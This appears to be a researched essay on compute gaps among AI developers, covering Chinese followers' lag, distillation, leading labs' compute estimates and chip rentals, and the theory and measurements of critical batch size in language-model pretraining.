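Followers' compute disadvantage is also often smaller in single training runs than in total resources. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, which would predict a lag of nearly 16 months if the two shared methods. By comparison, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5's training run is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out a little under six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Adding the time the frontier needs to gain those 1.8 points gives a lag of about seven months.

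The largest training run does not always produce the best model, either. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Grok 4 was half a year older than Kimi K2.5, but so was GPT-5. Some leaders have used their compute badly, so the compute ratio alone is a poor guide to how far behind a follower will be.

#### Distillation

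A threefold saving from distillation would reduce a tenfold gap to an effective gap of 3.3, and a ten-month delay to about five months. That saving alone could account for most of the difference, but this explanation calls for caution because better benchmarks remove much of the same difference. The sixtyfold estimate already reflects distillation, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

Distillation almost certainly happens. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in aggressive, targeted campaigns. Several Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation. Its contribution remains unmeasured, since nobody outside those companies knows what their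 models would have scored without it.

#### Models the leaders hold back

Estimates of the lag usually compare public release dates. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had o1 ready some time before announcing it. Withholding a model, or selling it only to selected customers, also stops rivals from distilling it. Developers rarely disclose how long these delays last, so the true lag is longer than the measured one by an unknown amount.

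If developers with a tenth of the compute are seven or eight months behind, their closeness is no longer very puzzling. For a tenfold gap to produce that lag, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would have to fall six- to tenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

### Whether the lag is growing

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months and 7 points, slightly less than its figures for early 2026. A change that small could come from which models were selected.

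In the summer of 2026, the followers seemed to be catching up. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the coding work that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas in their view nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. But by mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking as American developers released new models, The Korea Times reported.

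The strongest evidence of a shrinking gap came in October, when Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3 percent on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Scores that high leave little room for a lead to show, and DeepSeek's model still missed 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

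Later reports, however, suggest a wider gap. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the lag could reach nine months if the new restrictions hold, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six. It cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That 18-point gap is twice the one between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but Artificial Analysis had since switched to tests that were harder on Chinese models.

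The restrictions are a better reason to expect a longer lag. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such barriers. If distillation had been worth a factor of three, losing it completely would eventually lengthen a five-month lag to about ten months. But chips became scarcer at the same time, so even if the lag clearly grew, it would be unclear how much of the increase came from losing distillation.

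## How large the gaps among leading developers are in 2026

The Chinese developers trail five American companies, which differ much less from one another in compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute, equal to 1.74 million H100 chips, and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) had the least, equal to 0.62 million. OpenAI's total was 2.8 times SpaceXAI's, so by Nesov's rule no gap within this group should matter.

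### What each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the conversion to H100-equivalents uses each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. Peak speed doesn't measure how busy a developer keeps its chips.

The estimates differ a lot in quality. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of power and divided it among the kinds of chip Nvidia sold each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6 percent less than the power-based estimate. For SpaceXAI, Epoch could use chip counts the company had announced.

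The estimate of Anthropic's total compute depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an incentive to understate its rival's compute. But two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

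The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest. Epoch can estimate fairly well how many chips the parent companies own, but it had to guess that about half of the working chips serve the AI labs.

Epoch believes these five developers had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026, though it has not yet published estimates for Chinese companies. The table also includes four smaller developers, using figures from earlier sections. Those figures measure different things, so each ratio uses the most comparable OpenAI figure: its fleet at the end of 2024 for DeepSeek, its fleet at the end of 2025 for SSI, and the roughly $8 billion it spent on research compute in 2025 for Z.ai and MiniMax.

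| Developer | Date | Measure | Amount (90% range) | OpenAI's lead | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dec 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1 | Epoch AI | Fairly high |
| Google DeepMind | Dec 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.1 | Epoch AI | Low |
| Anthropic | Dec 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 1.5 | Epoch AI | Medium |
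| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Dec 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.8 | Epoch AI | Low |
| SpaceXAI | Dec 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 2.8 | Epoch AI | High |
| DeepSeek | Early 2025 | Nvidia Hopper chips | about 50,000 | 8 or more | Patel and colleagues | Low |
| SSI | 2025 | Money raised | $2 billion | 10 or more | Nesov | Low |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | Spending on research compute | $216 million | 37 | Denain and Wu | Medium |
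| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Spending on research compute | $141 million | 57 | Denain and Wu | Medium |

DeepSeek's ratio is a minimum because its Hopper chips included slower versions made for the Chinese market. SSI's ratio assumes that it spent all $2 billion renting chips for one year at $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, a typical price for long contracts in 2025. That would have paid for about 170,000 H100-equivalents and left nothing for salaries. The only figure for Mistral is Nesov's expectation, from early 2025, that it would be about ten times behind in 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so developers that depend on chips elsewhere share a much smaller supply.

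OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is larger in spending than in computing capacity. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.4 times Anthropic's electrical power and 1.5 times its computing capacity, but it had spent 2.4 times as much on cloud compute during the year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in 2025, in which case it paid for them for only part of the year. It also uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which cost less than Nvidia's.

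### Compute owned and compute rented out

Ownership gives a very different ranking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. That is nine times what SpaceX had in its two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at the end of 2025. Google's lead was only 2.6-fold in the compute available to the two companies' AI developers.

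Three deductions account for most of the difference. Some of the 5 million chips were not yet installed, leaving about 3.4 million in operation. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to customers including Anthropic. Search, advertising and other products use part of the rest. Epoch's median estimate of DeepMind's share of the working chips is 46 percent, with a range of 32 to 67 percent.

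Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used. About 1.7 million of Meta's were running, and roughly half of those were probably used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no AI chips. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

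Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle controlled 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A developer that rents from them often depends on its competitors. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns in its stock-market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first. Anthropic has therefore begun to lease whole data centres that partners will build and run for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

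In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Later deals raised the total value to as much as $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is close to Anthropic's total monthly compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The compute gap between Anthropic and SpaceXAI could therefore change greatly within a few months without anyone building a data centre.

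### How the gaps moved during 2026

No source gives comparable chip counts for all five developers in late 2026, so the newest figures mix spending, power and chips.

| Developer | Date | Measure | Amount | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 | Planned spending on compute | $50 billion | Epoch AI | Fairly high, from its president's testimony |
| Anthropic | Jul – Sep 2026 | Spending on compute and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | Josh You | Fairly high |
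| SpaceXAI | Mid-2026 | H100-equivalents left after renting to Anthropic | 1.1 million | Epoch AI | Medium |
| Meta | Oct 2026 | Power of its Hyperion site | 1.63 gigawatts | Heffernan | Low as a guide to its AI laboratory |
| Google | 2026 | Planned capital spending, whole company | up to $205 billion | 정 | Low as a guide to DeepMind |

Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI in compute spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports the company's quarterly bill, which compares with $433 million for all of 2023. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily through 2026 at its threefold yearly rate, it spent about $13.7 billion in the third quarter, 1.4 times as much as Anthropic, down from 2.4 times in 2025. Some forecasters expect both companies to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic may get less compute per dollar than OpenAI, though,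 because it has had to add capacity quickly and short-term contracts cost more per chip.

SpaceXAI has probably fallen further behind OpenAI, although SpaceX is building very fast. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, quotes a post of 25 September in which Elon Musk said Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs and Colossus 2 had 550,000, and promised 440,000 more by November. The total would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at Epoch's conversion rates, but Epoch's forecast implies only about 2.1 million by early 2027.

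SpaceX will rent out a large part of either total. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip for everything beyond its original contract, SpaceX will have rented out about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in all, including a small contract with the start-up Reflection AI. That would leave SpaceXAI with 0.9 to 1.6 million. If OpenAI triples its fleet during 2026, to about 5.2 million, it will have three to six times as many as SpaceXAI. Part of that gap would come from SpaceX's choice to rent out chips it could use itself.

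The computing power available to Meta's and Google's laboratories is harder to estimate. If filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, Meta's Hyperion site alone would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice what the company's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. But Heffernan takes the site's power figure second-hand from an Epoch database, and Meta has not disclosed how it divides the site between its laboratory and its other products. *천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나* (정, 2026) compares capital spending plans of up to $205 billion for Google's parent and $145 billion for Meta, but these cover entire companies. Both could give their laboratories more than OpenAI's $50 billion, but the plans do not show that they have done so.

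### The compute that leading developers do not use

The five developers' median estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at about 16 million at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation, which means the five used 38 percent. If chips took six months, the world total would fall to about 12 million. The five's share would rise, but to less than 6.1 million out of 12 million, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half.

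Other companies use all of the remainder for recommending content, generating images and video, biology, robotics, and running open-weight or less advanced language models. A developer that can outbid those users does not have to wait for new factories, so the gaps can change faster than the world's supply of chips grows.

A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have needed another 1.57 million H100-equivalents to match it. That was about 16 percent of all the compute the five did not use. The chips would have cost about $18 billion a year at $1.34 an hour. They would cost $62 billion a year at the roughly $4.50 an hour that Google pays SpaceX. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* puts Google's price at about twice the going rate for short rentals, which had risen 40 percent since February. A late bidder would push prices up further, so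 even $62 billion may be too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to take up this slack. Together they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's scenario, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent after five. After that, neither could keep growing faster than the industry, and either could gain on the other only by taking a larger part of a supply that the two already dominated.

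### Compute and the quality of models

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer outperforming rivals that have more compute. In June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index, although Anthropic began the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and three-quarters of DeepMind's. In October one of its models also had the top score on LiveBench.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably differed less in research compute than in total compute. Anthropic used 66 percent of its compute for research in the first half of 2026. If the share was the same at the end of 2025, it had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research then. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. That 1.1-fold lead is too small to test theories about the effects of a compute advantage.

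The table lists six pairs of developers, with judgements of their models from the first half of 2026. The developer with more compute comes first in each pair.

| Pair | Compute ratio, Dec 2025 | Better model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind | 1.1 | OpenAI | Agentic coding, May |
| Anthropic, Meta | 1.2 | Anthropic | Agentic tasks, April |
| DeepMind, Anthropic | 1.3 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis's index, June |
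| OpenAI, Anthropic | 1.5 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis's index, June |
| OpenAI, Meta | 1.8 | OpenAI | Agentic tasks, April |
| Anthropic, SpaceXAI | 1.9 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis's index, June |

The developer with more compute was ahead in four of the six pairs. Guessing at random would get three right on average. If models vary in efficiency as much as Mertens and colleagues found, picking the developer with more compute should be right about 3.4 times in six for gaps of these sizes. With the narrower spread in efficiency that may suit flagship models better, it should be right about 3.8 times. Four out of six is consistent with all three figures, and the pairs are not independent, since Anthropic's strong year decides four of them.

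#### xAI

xAI is the usual counterexample to the claim that a large compute advantage matters because, by Ord's estimate, it had scaled up the most but had only about the fifth-best model. Epoch's speculative estimates give Grok 4 about 7.6 times the training compute of GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If those estimates are roughly right, using well over three times as much compute in the final training run was not enough to put Grok 4 ahead.

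Although GPT-5's training run was smaller than Grok 4's, OpenAI had 1.9 times as much total compute as xAI at the end of 2024 and 2.8 times as much a year later. It spent heavily on the experiments that made the smaller run possible. The case is therefore strong evidence against judging developers by their largest training runs, but only weak evidence that compute itself matters little. It also does not prove that xAI's engineers were poor, since Mertens and colleagues rated xAI's larger models among the most efficient, though their data end before Grok 4.

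#### Meta

In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, one of the largest in the world. The biggest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 of these chips, and Meta never released the model. A large cluster does not guarantee a good model, though Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one run.

Meta's recovery is more informative. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the compute of Meta's AI laboratory grew about fourfold, but OpenAI's grew slightly faster, going from about 1.5 times Meta's to 1.8 times. Yet in April 2026 Muse Spark brought Meta much closer to the frontier. Most of that progress must have come from better methods, including those behind the tenfold saving Meta claims in pretraining, because Meta had not gained on OpenAI in compute. This supports Nesov's view that skill outweighs compute when the gap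 is below threefold.

#### Google

Nesov believed in February 2025 that Google probably had the most compute in principle, though not the most capable model. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents judging by its power supply, or 506,000 judging by its cloud bill. Google owned 1.36 million, about 3.5 times the lower OpenAI figure. Epoch's estimate for DeepMind alone is 420,000, with a range from 214,000 to 775,000.

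Nobody outside Google can therefore say whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI when Nesov wrote. Google's failure to lead may reflect how much of its compute went to cloud customers, search and advertising. That failure is a counterexample only to the idea that a company's chips help its AI laboratory whatever the company uses them for.

#### How much these cases can prove

The cases refute the idea that a modest lead in compute reliably produces the best model, but they cannot establish that a threefold lead has no effect. If models vary as much as those in Mertens and colleagues' data, a developer with three times the compute should win about 70 percent of the time. It would take about 47 independent comparisons at that ratio to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even contest by the usual statistical standard. Five companies that release a few flagship models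 a year and copy one another's methods cannot provide that many independent comparisons.

The group provides even less evidence about Nesov's higher grades, because no two of the five developers were ten times apart in compute. The group is also selected by success. A company with poor models finds it hard to raise money for more chips, while one with good models attracts customers whose spending funds them. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of the connection between compute and good models therefore exists because good models bring in money for compute.

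### The cost of entry

In June 2025, Nesov counted Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as able to train frontier models, and Epoch later ranked the same five companies highest in compute. Nesov was sure only that Google and OpenAI would keep up in 2026, and thought the other three plausibly would. Anthropic has kept up, while SpaceXAI now rents much of its capacity to competitors. The count of five may be too low, because Epoch does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models.

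Nesov estimated the price of each year's leading training system from the chips it would contain:

| Year | System | Nesov's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 GB200 chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 GB200 or GB300 chips, one gigawatt | $35–45 billion |

His price for 2024 is consistent with the $6 billion that xAI invested in Colossus that year. That money bought the first 100,000 Hopper chips and part of a second batch, so each chip may have cost slightly less than he thought.

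Nesov based his 2026 figures on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and called them a minimum. The largest sites have since exceeded that minimum. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips in September, by Musk's count, and Meta's Hyperion has 1.63 gigawatts. At Nesov's price per gigawatt, Hyperion would cost $57–73 billion. That estimate relies on his price rather than on reports of what SpaceX or Meta paid, so the two sites confirm the size of his 2026 system better than its cost.

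A newcomer can rent chips instead of building a site, but renting has become very expensive. At the price Google pays SpaceX, 400,000 chips cost about $40 billion a year, which equals Nesov's cost estimate for the entire site. At half that price, roughly the short-term rate, they would still cost $20 billion a year. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which at Google's price per chip rents about 18,000 GPUs, or 45,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 39 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

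The established companies can pay because of their other businesses or their customers. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Google's parent could cover the middle of Nesov's price range for 2026 with about ten weeks of its planned capital spending. Anthropic has no such parent, but its growth has allowed it to sign very large contracts. Forlini puts its commitments at $542–567 billion, and Tom's Hardware gets about $800 billion by adding up the minimums, maximums and estimates in every deal the prospectus names.

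Anthropic is the kind of exception Nesov allowed for, a company with impressive results to show investors. A start-up with a promising idea but no successful product has a harder time raising money, because it has to do so before it can show investors what the idea does at full scale. Nesov estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about a year to build, and Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead.

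## Critical batch size and how fast it grows

A company that can pay for a hundred times as many chips as its rival still has to use them in one training run. In his argument about ordinary chips, Nesov assumes it can, because he expects the critical batch size to grow fast enough with scale. Researchers have measured this growth, so this is one of the few parts of his argument that anyone can check with arithmetic.

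### Dividing one update among many chips

Training is a sequence of updates, or steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the backward pass produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The training program then moves the parameters a short way in that direction. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the current one finishes. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, which would take almost three days at one second per step. Extra chips can shorten the run only by making each step faster or by making each step improve the model more, so that fewer steps are needed.

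Engineers have three main ways of dividing a training step among chips. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients and make the same update, so they stay identical. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips carry out parts of the same multiplication and exchange results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. To keep every group busy, the program cuts the batch into portions and starts each portion before the previous one has finished.

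Large runs combine these methods, so the number of chips equals the number of copies times the number of chips per copy. Adding copies usually puts the least load on the network, because copies exchange gradients only once per step. But each copy needs text to process, so doubling the number of copies doubles the batch size if each copy processes the same amount.

### From noisy gradients to a critical batch size

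The ideal gradient would average over all the text the model could learn from. A batch gives an estimate of that gradient, and a small batch gives a poor one. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate much better, so each step can be longer and make more progress. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation per step but adds almost no progress.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the change occurs. Let G be the true gradient, Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples (how much they vary around G), and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. If the program takes a step of size ε along the gradient estimated from B examples, the expected loss afterwards is approximately

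L − ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The term with ε is the gain from moving downhill. The term with ε² is the penalty for moving too far on a curved surface. Part of that penalty would remain even with a perfect gradient, and the rest comes from noise and shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the best ε gives

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG) is the gradient noise scale. A step with a batch of exactly this size achieves half of what a step with a perfect gradient would.

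The same formula leads to a rule for a whole run, if B_noise stays constant throughout. Let S_min be the number of steps a run would need with perfect gradients. With a batch of B it needs

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples it processes is E = B × S, or S_min × (B_noise + B). This total is smallest when the batch is tiny, and its minimum is E_min = S_min × B_noise. Therefore S/S_min − 1 equals B_noise/B, and E/E_min − 1 equals B/B_noise. Multiplying the two gives

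(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

In a real run the noise scale changes, so McCandlish and colleagues averaged over many steps and arrived at the same relation. They define the critical batch size by fitting this curve to the results of actual training runs:

B_crit = E_min / S_min

| Batch size (B_crit = 1) | Steps (S_min = 1) | Data (E_min = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
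| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose a developer is training at the critical batch size and quadruples both its batch size and its number of chips. The number of training steps falls from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum, and the amount of data rises from 2 to 5 times the minimum. The run takes about 63 percent of the original time and uses 2.5 times as much compute. Below the critical size, increasing the batch saves much more time for less extra compute. Raising it from a fifth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps to a third and increases the data by two-thirds.

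The derivation makes several assumptions that McCandlish and colleagues call unfounded, so their experiments matter more than the algebra. They tested eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale also rose during training. Once a model has learned the obvious patterns, its true gradient is small compared with the differences between examples, so averaging over more examples helps.

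### Growth with data

Kaplan and colleagues tied the critical batch size of language models to their loss L:

B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ tokens / L^4.8

A model whose loss is 10 percent lower can use a batch about 1.65 times as large. Combined with the paper's law for loss and compute, this relation means that the best batch size grows with compute C as C^0.24, or about threefold for every hundredfold increase. For the paper's biggest models, the critical size at the end of training was one to two million tokens.

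Loss falls when a model has more parameters or trains on more data, so this formula cannot separate the two effects. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate them in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which requires deciding the run's length in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so that they could stop whenever a model reached the target.

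The critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size when data grew in proportion to parameters. When larger models trained on the same 3.07 billion tokens that suited the 151-million-parameter model, the exponent was 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use a batch only 22 percent larger. A 302-million-parameter model was also trained on about a quarter to four times its usual amount of data, and its critical batch size rose much as it had when model size and data grew together. Data therefore explained nearly all of the growth. Ten times as much data raises the critical batch size by a factor of 10^0.47, or 2.95.

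Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the weak effect of model size. With suitable settings, very wide networks follow almost the same path through training whatever their width, so beyond some point, widening the network further doesn't raise the critical batch size. They also proved that in linear regression, a simplified problem, the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of data. This happens when most of the remaining error comes from noise, since larger batches reduce that kind of error.

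#### Two definitions

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size differently from McCandlish and colleagues, so the two groups would get different values for the same training runs. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum amount of data. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. On McCandlish's curve, that 20 percent overhead occurs at a fifth of McCandlish's critical batch size.

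The ratio is not exactly five, because Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead from a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, not from an infinitely small one. If the number of steps is a + b/B, McCandlish's critical size is b/a and Zhang's is

b/(5a) + 1.2 × 256 sequences

For example, when the critical batch size is five million tokens by McCandlish's definition, it is about 1.16 million by Zhang's. Someone who compares published figures without checking which definition each one uses could conclude that the critical batch size had changed fourfold when it hadn't changed.

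The fixed second term also makes growth look slower. Subtracting it from Zhang's fitted values for 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters raises the exponent from 0.47 to about 0.6. With that exponent, ten times as much data would allow a batch about four times as large, rather than three times.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used the doubling definition directly, which avoids this problem. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to find how much data was needed to reach a target loss. They then fitted McCandlish's relation to the results. The exponent was slightly below 0.5 for their smaller runs and between about 0.49 and 0.53 for all runs together. These values are closer to 0.47 than to 0.6, although the two teams used different data, architectures and learning-rate schedules.

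Bergsma and colleagues, who work at the chip company Cerebras, also explain why loss had seemed to determine the critical batch size. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a large model trained on less, but they found that the small model could use a larger batch. A single curve against loss therefore did not fit models with different ratios of data to parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports the same view with a different formula and two other text datasets. In its fitted law, the number of steps needed at each batch size changes with the amount of data but hardly changes with model size.

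### How firm the measurements are

All these exponents come from small runs. Zhang's experiments used at most about 24 billion tokens, while DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 600 times more. Over that range, even a small error in the exponent noticeably changes the estimate. Extrapolating Zhang's fit to V3's data gives a critical batch size of about 35 million tokens, but if the exponent were 0.05 lower beyond 24 billion tokens, the estimate would be about 26 million.

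Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, used a different method to measure the critical batch size in larger runs. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and trained each for another two billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss for smaller batches. In OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, it started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

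The similar result for both model sizes fits the finding that the number of parameters has little effect on critical batch size. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with the finding that critical batch size grows steadily with data. The average over a whole run can keep rising for a while after the critical batch size at each moment has levelled off, because the early part counts for less and less. But the average cannot exceed the plateau, so it would eventually stop rising if the plateau is real and general. Merrill and colleagues are unsure whether their curves are compatible with the growth that the other two teams found. They also chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and a longer test might have allowed larger batches to recover.

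More seriously, Merrill and colleagues found that the noise scale underestimated the usable batch by several orders of magnitude in both models. The original theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The easily measured version of the noise scale also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (late 2026) still treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for why large batches stop helping, but not as an exact way to find the limit.

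McCandlish's trade-off between steps and data has held up better, with exceptions. Bergsma and colleagues found that it fits well except for very small batches. The formula implies that the smallest batch always saves the most data, but their 610-million-parameter model had its best loss with 252 sequences per batch and did worse with 63. This error matters little to a developer that wants to add chips, because it would be using large batches. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) raises the broader objection that the original formula fails under a common schedule in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. A developer using that schedule cannot safely rely on the table above.

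Some experiments suggest that the true limit is higher than Zhang's fit, which gives about 1.2 million tokens per batch for a run of 10.4 billion tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on that much data with batches from 256,000 to two million tokens, and the best losses differed by at most 0.004. Its training method differed from Zhang's and may have tolerated large batches better. Researchers who only need a safe choice tend to stay below the fit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reduced the fitted limit by 20 percent and rounded down to a power of two. Its runs ranged from one billion to 152 billion tokens, for which the fitted limit rises from 0.4 to 4.1 million tokens.

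### Raising the limit

One way for a developer to use larger batches is to start small and increase the batch size during training, since the critical size is small at first and then grows. Merrill and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size rose. The model needed 43 percent fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

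Another method is to replace the optimizer. AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and rescales each update so that its strong and weak directions have roughly equal size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared the two with batches of 128,000 to 16 million tokens. Muon needed less data to reach the same loss, and its advantage did not shrink as batches grew. To reach one target loss, models with one, two and four billion parameters each needed about two billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon.

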